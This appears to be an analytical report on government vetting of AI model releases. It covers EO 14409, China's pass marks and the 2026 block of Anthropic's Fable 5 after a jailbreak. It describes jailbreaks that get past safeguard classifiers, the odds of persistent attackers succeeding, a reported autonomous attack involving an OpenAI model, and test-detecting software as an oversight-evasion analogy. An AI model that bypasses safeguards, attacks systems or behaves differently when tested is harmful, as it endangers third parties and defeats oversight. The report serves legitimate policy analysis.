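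A before-and-after comparison cannot show what caused the drop. New drugs had started to become rarer before 1962, and they became rarer in other countries too, possibly because chemists had already made the easiest discoveries. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas therefore compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the amendments explain the difference, they roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug. That explanation is far from certain, because the two countries' drug industries differed in other ways, but the comparison is better evidence than the American figures alone.

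British patients got many medicines sooner than Americans did, a gap that the pharmacologist William Wardell called the "drug lag". They also got practolol, a heart drug that went on sale in Britain in 1970 and damaged some patients' eyes. The FDA had never approved the drug, which its maker withdrew from general use in 1975.

Some of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers rather than from the standard of proof. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers with the money, in return for meeting deadlines. Drug makers still had to prove as much as before, but their applications spent less time in a queue. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most 56,000 to drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later had to remove. A government that made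 every AI release wait for a testing body as small as CAISI would probably create a similar queue.

The right standard of proof also depends on how badly people need the product. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated how large a risk of approving an ineffective drug regulators should accept for different diseases. The usual limit is 2.5 per cent. They put the best limit above 20 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but found that 2.5 per cent was too high for some milder conditions.

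Delay may hurt AI developers more than drug companies. A good drug stays useful for decades, so a year of review uses up a small part of its life, but rivals can overtake a frontier model within months. On the other hand, a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, while a criminal using Heron could harm people who don't use it.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, concerns only the danger of hacking. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to build two things.

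The first is a classified set of tests, or benchmark, for measuring how good models are at hacking. The agencies also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

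The second is a voluntary framework, which the agencies had to design with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", subject to rules on confidentiality, security and trade-secret protection. The government and the developer then choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

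The order does not require anyone to prove that a model is safe. Crossing the threshold shows that a model is good at hacking, but the order does not specify what the developer's safeguards must then achieve, or what officials should do if they dislike what they find. It also does not specify what happens when the 30 days end. The 1938 drug law at least specified what happened if an official did not respond. The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the order sets no limit on the time between that release and a public launch.

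Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train models to do well or badly on its questions, and for foreign governments to learn which skills worry American officials most. But it also makes the decisions hard to check. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the NSA director helps both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. A developer that disagreed with a decision might not be allowed to see the threshold it was disputing.

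The final clause of section 3 states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing or approval process. Defense One described the order as explicitly prohibiting such a process, but the clause limits only section 3, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers unchanged. The Commerce Department therefore did not contradict the order's text when it used export law ten days later to require a licence for two of Anthropic's models, though it may have contradicted the order's purpose.

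### The framework nobody published

A White House official said the framework was complete by its 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The following Tuesday, White House staff went through it with selected companies. Companies that were not invited learned nothing about it. The order classified only the benchmark and did not say whether the framework should be public, but the White House decided to keep it private, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

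The companies present had commented on an earlier draft, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final version, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so even they had to rely largely on memory. People who had seen it said that it had no process for publicly reporting incidents, and that they still did not know how to approach the government, who would examine the models or exactly which models counted. One said the definition amounted to the government assuming that developers would know when they were making a new frontier model.

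Some of the contents leaked. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that, according to three people familiar with the policy, it would not apply to open-weight models. If they were right, the framework leaves out the kind of release that nobody can reverse. One defence is that open models were less capable than the best American ones at the time, though they were only some months behind and would eventually cross a fixed threshold on hacking ability. The exemption may also exist because the scheme is voluntary and many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that were unlikely to volunteer.

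More than two dozen organisations asked the White House to release its AI framework, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. They included the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute and the consumer group Public Citizen. The coalition argued that secrecy could entrench the biggest developers, because smaller companies and makers of open models would not know the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports a similar warning from critics that the government might be quietly deciding who got a head start.

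On 1 September Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argued that the government set up the whole process without any legal authority. In September the two sides agreed on what the government would search for, but the administration then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

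The government refused to release the records in a letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) examines the index that came with the letter, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. The framework itself is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The government cited a draft executive order from May as the framework's legal authority, but withheld that order too. It said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is surprising because officials had shown the framework to a roomful of company staff, although those staff may have promised to keep it confidential. By early November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal, and the framework remained unpublished.

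The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, nearly all of them emails, naming the trusted partners that the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest dates from 25 June, so officials were already clearing individual customers five weeks before they finished the framework for doing so. According to the index, the names came from customer lists that the companies had submitted. If this is how "working together" to choose partners operates in practice, the developer proposes partners for the government to approve.

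### Is it a licence in all but name?

The administration says that participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any power to compel it. A White House official told Axios in September that the administration was still working with industry on how to carry out the framework. The America First Policy Institute, a supportive think tank close to President Trump, said that a formal framework standardises how companies roll out new capabilities and gives the government earlier knowledge of them. A developer might reasonably prefer such a framework to improvised phone calls.

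Critics reply that a government's request is hard to refuse when that government has just shown what it can do. After 12 June, the industry was asking whether Anthropic was a special case. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) concludes that it was not, because news came later that month that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval.

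Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest version of the argument. It argues, mainly from the order of events, that a series of steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single one does. The White House promised on 2 June not to create a licence, and on 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go only to a small group of partners at first, and said this was at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. In July the administration gave what Axios called a "green light" for the wider release.

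Conner accepts that governments should sometimes be able to block a model, and concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to a power with no published rules. Without such rules, officials could, for example, secretly name one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. Conner wants Congress to give the president an explicit but temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court.

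Critics on the right have mostly focused on secrecy and unpredictability. Dean Ball, the former adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the sudden block in June, and Londoño (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, criticised the decision to keep the testing framework private. Americans for Prosperity and R Street signed the letter to the White House, which did not commit them to the view that the framework is a licence. But people who dislike regulation and people who want more of it have much the same reasons to worry about a rule that companies cannot read.

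Calling a process a de facto licence implies that developers wait for approval and expect to suffer if they launch without it. There is good evidence that developers wait, at least in the case of GPT-5.6. The evidence that they expect to suffer is weaker, and is mainly what happened to Anthropic, under a different law and with models that were already public. A developer that declined the government's request and launched anyway would be a much better test, but the critics do not cite one. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate, such as wanting to remain a government supplier. Still, after June, few companies would have assumed that launching without approval carried no risk.

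If the government's clearance of an AI release is a licence, it is an unusual one, because the developer cannot look up what it has to prove. A drug company that fails to win approval can find out what the law required and demand a hearing. Executive Order 14409, by contrast, states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The public also cannot tell what clearance means. Officials may have found GPT-5.6 safe, found it no better at hacking than its rivals, or had no objections left.

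### China's pass marks

China has a compulsory process with published standards. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a company must file a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots. The measures do not apply to companies that develop or use such systems without offering them to the public in mainland China, so developing a model does not by itself require a filing.

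The developer does most of the testing or hires someone to do it. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from February 2024, turned the law's general duties into numerical requirements that the developer must meet. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 follows the same approach. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups, ranging from content that undermines state power or "core socialist values" to discrimination, breaches of business ethics and violations of privacy.

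- **Training data.** Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.
- **Answers.** The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and draws at least 1,000 of them at random. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
- **Refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300 or more questions that it ought to refuse.
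- **Excessive refusals.** It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a similar sample of questions that it ought to answer, some of them on sensitive subjects such as China's political system.

The last requirement is unusual in safety regulation because the developer must prove that it has not been too cautious. Without this requirement, a company could pass by building a chatbot that refused to discuss anything.

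The developer also gives the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration access to the service, so that officials can check the results with their own questions before the national office decides. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that many of these questions concerned politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one AI company said that the company failed the first time without getting a clear explanation, asked other companies what to change, and passed the second time after months of work. So the published pass marks cover only part of what a Chinese developer has to prove, and developers have to guess the rest.

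The authorities had cleared 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Apps that merely build on a cleared model go through a lighter local registration. The Cyberspace Administration publishes the names of services that pass but not those that fail, so outsiders cannot work out how demanding the process is. A large number of approvals could mean that the tests are easy or that companies keep adjusting their services until they pass.

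These pass marks suit the danger that Chinese officials mainly have in mind, a chatbot that tells ordinary users something forbidden, but they would suit Heron badly because a criminal can keep trying. If a model refused 95 per cent of harmful requests, and each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, a criminal would be more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts. An official worried about attacks on hospitals would need to know how Heron performed against somebody who persisted after being refused.

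## The block and clearance of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026

In June 2026 American officials had to judge how well Anthropic's Fable 5 would hold up against persistent attackers while the public was already using it. They let Anthropic release the model, blocked it three days later, and lifted the block after another 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the decisions in three letters to the company. People on both sides have given reporters conflicting accounts.

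### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had heavy safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its invitation-only scheme for organisations that defend computer systems.

The government knew that the launch was coming, but accounts differ on whether it had approved it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had given notice several times and that officials did not object. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that it had received explicit approval. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* records that a person close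 to the company told Reuters the government had helped to test Fable 5 and then approved it. None of these sources produced a document showing whether officials had approved the launch or only not objected to it.

Researchers at Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic and a business partner, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to Fortune (2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another matter, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon may not have volunteered its opinion, as *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback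 on the model.

On Friday 12 June, at 1 p.m., officials rang Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". They gave no details, according to a source at the company. Lutnick's letter imposing the licence requirement for foreign users arrived at 5.21 p.m. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rang to say the letter would take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

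Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

### The grounds in the three letters

In the 12 June letter, Lutnick relied on two legal powers. Mayer Brown explained that one allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

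Lutnick did not explain why the limits were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. He also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out. His letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, although officials told the company they believed there was a way to jailbreak the model.

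An earlier dispute may explain the reference to foreign intelligence. A couple of weeks before the order, officials had threatened export controls because Anthropic had given an organisation abroad access to Mythos. The White House believed that the organisation, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic ended the organisation's access, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the threat had been unnecessary.

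The legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it, and people use Fable 5 remotely. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein nevertheless found the legal authority plausible, but called the facts "murky". One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order but dropped the case once the controls had ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit ended without a ruling on the law or the facts.

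The table sorts what Lutnick wrote, as far as the press has quoted it, by kind of claim.

| Date | What Lutnick wrote | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Foreign military intelligence might obtain the models | An official's statement of a danger, with no test cited |
| 26 June | Work with Anthropic has "yielded significant progress" | Attestation, by Lutnick himself |
| 26 June | The department has evaluated "diversion risks" | Possibly a state test, with no method or result |
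| 26 June | "Appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners | Attestation, by Lutnick himself |
| 26 June | Anthropic will work with the government on protocols, standards and releases | Commitment |
| 30 June | Anthropic has taken steps to address the risks | Attestation, by Lutnick himself |
| 30 June | The department has evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" | Possibly a state test, with no method or result |
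| 30 June | Anthropic will detect and address security risks | Commitment |
| 30 June | Anthropic will work on protocols, standards and releases, including for future models | Commitment |
| 30 June | Anthropic will tell the government of any malicious activity | Commitment |
| 26 and 30 June | Lutnick may change his mind | A reserved power, which gives the commitments some force |

Anthropic's main argument throughout was that other models could do the same things, but the table includes no comparisons with other models. In the passages that have become public, Lutnick does not say that this argument persuaded him.

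The attestations are unusual because Lutnick signed them rather than the developer. A developer can expect trouble if it signs a false statement about its own product, but Lutnick risked at most embarrassment because the product was someone else's. His statements are therefore only as reliable as the evaluation behind them, which the public has not seen.

Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes the full sentence in which Lutnick determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place". He found them sufficient "to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, which is narrower than finding that the models had become hard to jailbreak. Mythos 5 has fewer built-in safeguards than Fable 5, which stayed blocked for four more days, so he probably had in mind, at least in part, the list of approved organisations attached to the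 letter. Restricting a model to known customers is a safeguard, but it isn't evidence of how the model would behave with anyone else.

Lutnick kept the power to reverse both clearances. In the letter of 26 June he reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change" and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported. Four days later he added another trigger, Anthropic's failure to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) noted that he set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm was not neutral, having represented Legion LegalTech, but its claim can be checked against the letter.

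### Anthropic's tests and CAISI's verdict

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which the company published on the day the controls ended, gives the most detailed technical account. It reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the demonstration, and it named eight, including its own small model Haiku 4.5. Although the developer ran this comparison itself, anyone with Amazon's report and an OpenAI account could repeat the test and show if Anthropic's claim was false. The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that the reported results gave criminals nothing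 new. It is weaker evidence about what further help a determined attacker might have obtained from Fable 5 by the same method.

Anthropic's answer to that worry depends on how its filters work. It uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests and answers. The company deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that somebody who slipped past them would usually get only as far as this "safety margin". It sorts jailbreaks by how much further they go:

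- a minor jailbreak reaches only the margin, or slightly beyond it;
- a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour;
- a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

Anthropic classified Amazon's finding, and every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then, as minor. But officials said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the stronger model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The two descriptions cannot both be right unless officials had seen something that Anthropic had not.

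Anthropic thought the problem minor but trained a new classifier to address it, and reported that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company did not say how many attempts it tested. If exactly 1 per cent of attempts succeeded, independently of one another, an attacker would need 69 attempts for a better than even chance of getting through. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and that it also looks for patterns of misuse. Those two claims matter more than the percentage in judging the risk from a persistent criminal.

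The figure also measures success against the technique that the classifier was trained to stop. A company with otherwise poor safeguards could have reported a similar figure by building a filter against one known technique. The figure is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported fault, but very little evidence about unreported faults. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes these to an older model, Opus 4.8.

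A test by someone other than Anthropic would be stronger evidence. Anthropic wrote that researchers at CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI seems to have published nothing about these tests, so the public has only Anthropic's brief report of its verdict, which gives no numbers, no account of the method and no indication of what the safeguards were strong compared with. Two weeks later, Spencer Fane nonetheless repeated the claim without qualification, writing that CAISI had "independently tested" the safeguards and agreed on their strength.

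An unnamed US official told Axios that Anthropic's engineers came to Washington to show that they had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the National Security Agency told them that their changes were not good enough, and the company had to make more. This is compatible with Anthropic's account if CAISI rejected an early fix and praised a later one. The accounts are harder to reconcile on the original safeguards, because Anthropic says CAISI praised those too, while the same government had treated them as grounds for taking the model off the market.

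It is also unclear what the government had tested before it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter arrived on Friday afternoon, so any test of Amazon's finding in between took about a day at most. Anthropic complained that day that it had received only verbal evidence. Kessler may have meant the tests officials ran before the launch, in which case the government had apparently seen the results and not objected.

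### What Anthropic promised

During the talks in mid-June, the government was "seeking assurances the models cannot be used to harm the US", according to a Reuters report in Dawn. No developer could honestly give that assurance, and Anthropic had said repeatedly that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. The promises that Lutnick listed on 30 June cover Anthropic's own actions, so the company can keep them, but they do not guarantee that the models will never be used to harm the US.

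Anthropic published its own list of four commitments on the same day.

- **Early access.** Government testers will get models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
- **Information.** The company will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and hand over its threat reports before publishing them.
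- **Resources.** It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for testing and security.

The two lists overlap but are not identical. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would report "any malicious activity", which, taken literally, would include every attempted fraud by any of its users. Anthropic promised to report what was "significant", but did not say who would decide what counted as significant, and set no deadline beyond "quickly". If the two sides disagree over an unreported incident, each could cite its own wording.

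There may also be more promises than the public knows about. Lutnick introduced his list with "among other things", according to Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. The European Court of Human Rights would first ask whether it had seen the terms of an assurance. In this case, outsiders have seen only the two parties' summaries.

Anthropic acknowledged that its commitments partly reflected existing work, since it had collaborated with the government on pre-launch testing for nearly two years. That testing had not prevented the June dispute. The most useful additions are probably the promises to give testers the safeguards as well as the model and to let them try each new fix, because the dispute was over safeguards.

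### A real risk or a narrow finding

The administration objected to both the model and Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei refused when the administration asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness". Officials said they had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company, and one claimed they couldn't reach Amodei at first because he was at a wellness retreat.

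Sources close to Anthropic denied nearly all of this. They said that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. They did not claim that it had agreed to take the model down when first asked. Nolan, citing Politico, reported that Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow. Both sides could be right on the main point if Amodei was willing to fix Fable 5 but not to withdraw it in the meantime.

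Officials were right to care how Anthropic responded, because a company's reaction to bad news is evidence of how far they can trust its other statements. But a developer that dismisses a fault is dangerous only if the fault is serious. Dismissing a trivial fault is accurate, though it may be tactless.

Many outside experts thought the issue was trivial. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, led by former Facebook chief security officer Alex Stamos, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that other leading models had the same issue and that the block hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.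 She thought defenders need models to do exactly what Fable 5 had done.

These people know the subject, and several staked their reputations on a claim that others could check. They also had reasons to want the model back, since security companies use such models every day. Anthropic had shown Moussouris the report. They could not assess anything the government kept secret. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence the officials had. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company.

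The two sides also seem to have been assessing different things. CyberScoop reported that officials were concerned with how easily the safeguards could be bypassed, reasoning that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too. The experts focused on what the bypass gave access to, and replied that the researchers had not reached any dangerous new ability. An easy bypass is still a warning about the safeguards, even if it leads only to harmless material. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* took roughly this view, arguing that if people could easily jailbreak the safeguards, the risks could be large enough that they would justify intervention in other technologies.

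Developers and governments had no agreed scale for settling such a disagreement. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison is right. It might score higher on ease of use, since Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple.

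On the first night of the block, one official told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). On this view, a new filter would not have solved the problem, because Fable 5 had arrived before government systems were ready.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

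On 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during the limited release of GPT-5.6, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. The government's request came out of OpenAI's talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June, the same day that Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a separate list of organisations.

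*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that about 20 customers had approval at the launch and that OpenAI did not name them. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" with no law or oversight. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

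Nobody has reported an explicit threat to OpenAI, though Kessler came close to making one in July, after the event. When asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

OpenAI gave three public reasons for considering GPT-5.6 acceptable. The first two were that the most capable version, Sol, was better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, and that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold. Both claims rest on OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI also set the threshold. The third was that it offered stronger safeguards and a gradual release in response to unforeseen risks, which it admitted were possible, especially if somebody combined the model with other tools.

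On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release. No letters like those Lutnick sent to Anthropic seem to have been made public in this case, so outsiders don't even have a list of promises. Officials had been holding daily technical discussions with OpenAI, which suggests that they looked at more than the customer list but doesn't show what they found.

Officials can have learned very little about misuse from the preview. It lasted only 12 days, and they had picked a small group of customers they trusted to take part. These customers had no reason to attack hospitals, and most would not have spent time trying to break the model's safeguards. An absence of misuse was therefore almost as likely with weak safeguards as with strong ones. The delay may still have been useful if the customers spent it repairing their own systems.

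### A reported attack by an OpenAI model

By 4 August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were available for US government work. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of them had been "involved in executing an autonomous digital attack" some weeks earlier. That description is not specific enough to show that officials had cleared a dangerous model.

Four weeks before 4 August was 7 July, the day before the reported go-ahead. If the attack happened in late June or early July, officials might have known about it when they agreed to the wider release. An attack in late July could not have influenced their decision, although it might show that they had missed something.

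The setting matters even more. Testers often remove a model's safeguards and tell it to attack a practice network. Success there would show what the model can do, but nothing about the version customers use. An attack on a real organisation by the public version would be a serious failure of the safeguards that officials were supposed to have examined. "Involved in" could also mean anything from planning the whole operation to writing part of its code.

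Until somebody establishes these facts, the episode should not count for or against the July decision. The government's willingness to use the models afterwards doesn't settle whether that decision was right either. Agencies use ChatGPT Enterprise, which is authorised under FedRAMP, a federal programme that checks whether cloud services protect government data. A service could pass that check even if its model was good at attacking other people's computers.

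### Why the models came back

Some facts about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are reasonably secure because both sides confirm them, despite disagreeing about almost everything else. Anthropic and the unnamed official both said that government testers examined the new safeguards and that Anthropic changed them during the talks. Both sides also confirm that the company made promises about future releases. Accounts that suit only the person giving them deserve less trust. Tech Policy Press warned in the first days that almost everything on the public record was second-hand, and that much of it came from people with a stake in the outcome.

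Outsiders cannot tell which of these factors decided the clearance. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, presented it as an exchange in which the government lifted the controls in return for three commitments. Lutnick, in his own post, gave the evaluation of diversion risks as the reason and added that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business reported that it was unclear what changes or assurances had led officials to reverse their decision.

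The new filter cannot fully explain the clearance, because it protects Fable 5, and on 30 June Lutnick also withdrew every control on Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic could then legally offer Mythos 5 to foreign partners without a licence, but it said it was still coordinating with the government before expanding access. Officials may have relied more on that cooperation than on anything they had learned about the model.

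Other explanations fit the dates equally well. The government may have finished strengthening its own systems, as the official had predicted on 12 June. The experts' comparison may have persuaded people privately. Politics could also have played a part. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) noted that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. A source familiar with the administration's thinking had told Axios that, if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might simply be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy".

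Four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked for the information that would distinguish between these explanations. In a letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office, they requested the technical evaluations behind the order, the criteria for lifting it, and the results of any tests of rival models against the same standard. They asked for answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for its first customers. They seem to have received no public reply.

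## Signed statements that a product meets the rules

When Lutnick declared that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for Mythos 5, he was vouching for another organisation's product. Usually the maker signs the attestation, a statement that its product meets the rules. Under self-certification, the maker needs only that signed statement to start selling, and no official checks the product first.

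In the United States, the government publishes safety standards for car brakes, airbags and other equipment. The manufacturer satisfies itself that a new car meets them, attaches a label certifying this, and ships the car to dealers. Afterwards, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some cars from dealers and tests them. If a car fails, the manufacturer may have to recall every car of that type and pay a fine. The law also forbids a manufacturer to certify a car if reasonable care would have shown that the certificate was false, so manufacturers can be punished for carelessness as well as lying.

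Self-certification suits cars because officials can buy a car without asking the manufacturer and measure its stopping distance. A car company also has factories and a brand to lose, so it can't easily disappear after a scandal. If any of these conditions is missing, the signed statement is less reliable.

The chance of catching a false statement also depends on how long the product stays on the market. Suppose officials test a random 5 per cent of products each year. A car that sells for six years has about a 26 per cent chance of being tested, but an AI model that its developer replaces after six months has less than a 3 per cent chance. Officials who want to rely on signed statements about AI models would have to check a much larger share of them or check them much sooner.

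### Volkswagen's diesel engines

American law requires a manufacturer to get an exhaust emissions certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it sells a model, but the agency relies heavily on the manufacturer's own test results and its description of the emission controls. The EPA certified Volkswagen's diesel cars from the 2009 model year onwards after the company stated in its applications that the cars met the limit on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

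The applications did not mention software in the cars that detected the official laboratory test. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but the software made them much less effective on the road.

The researchers who exposed this were studying how clean diesel cars sold in America were in everyday driving, not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to take the measurements. In 2013 the team put portable measuring equipment in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove them on five routes in California that included motorways, city streets and hills. They also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

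The limit was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times as much, depending on the route, and the Passat 5 to 20 times as much. The BMW mostly stayed at or below the limit, which made it unlikely that the equipment or the routes had caused the high readings. Both Volkswagens passed when the team tested them in a laboratory using the official procedure.

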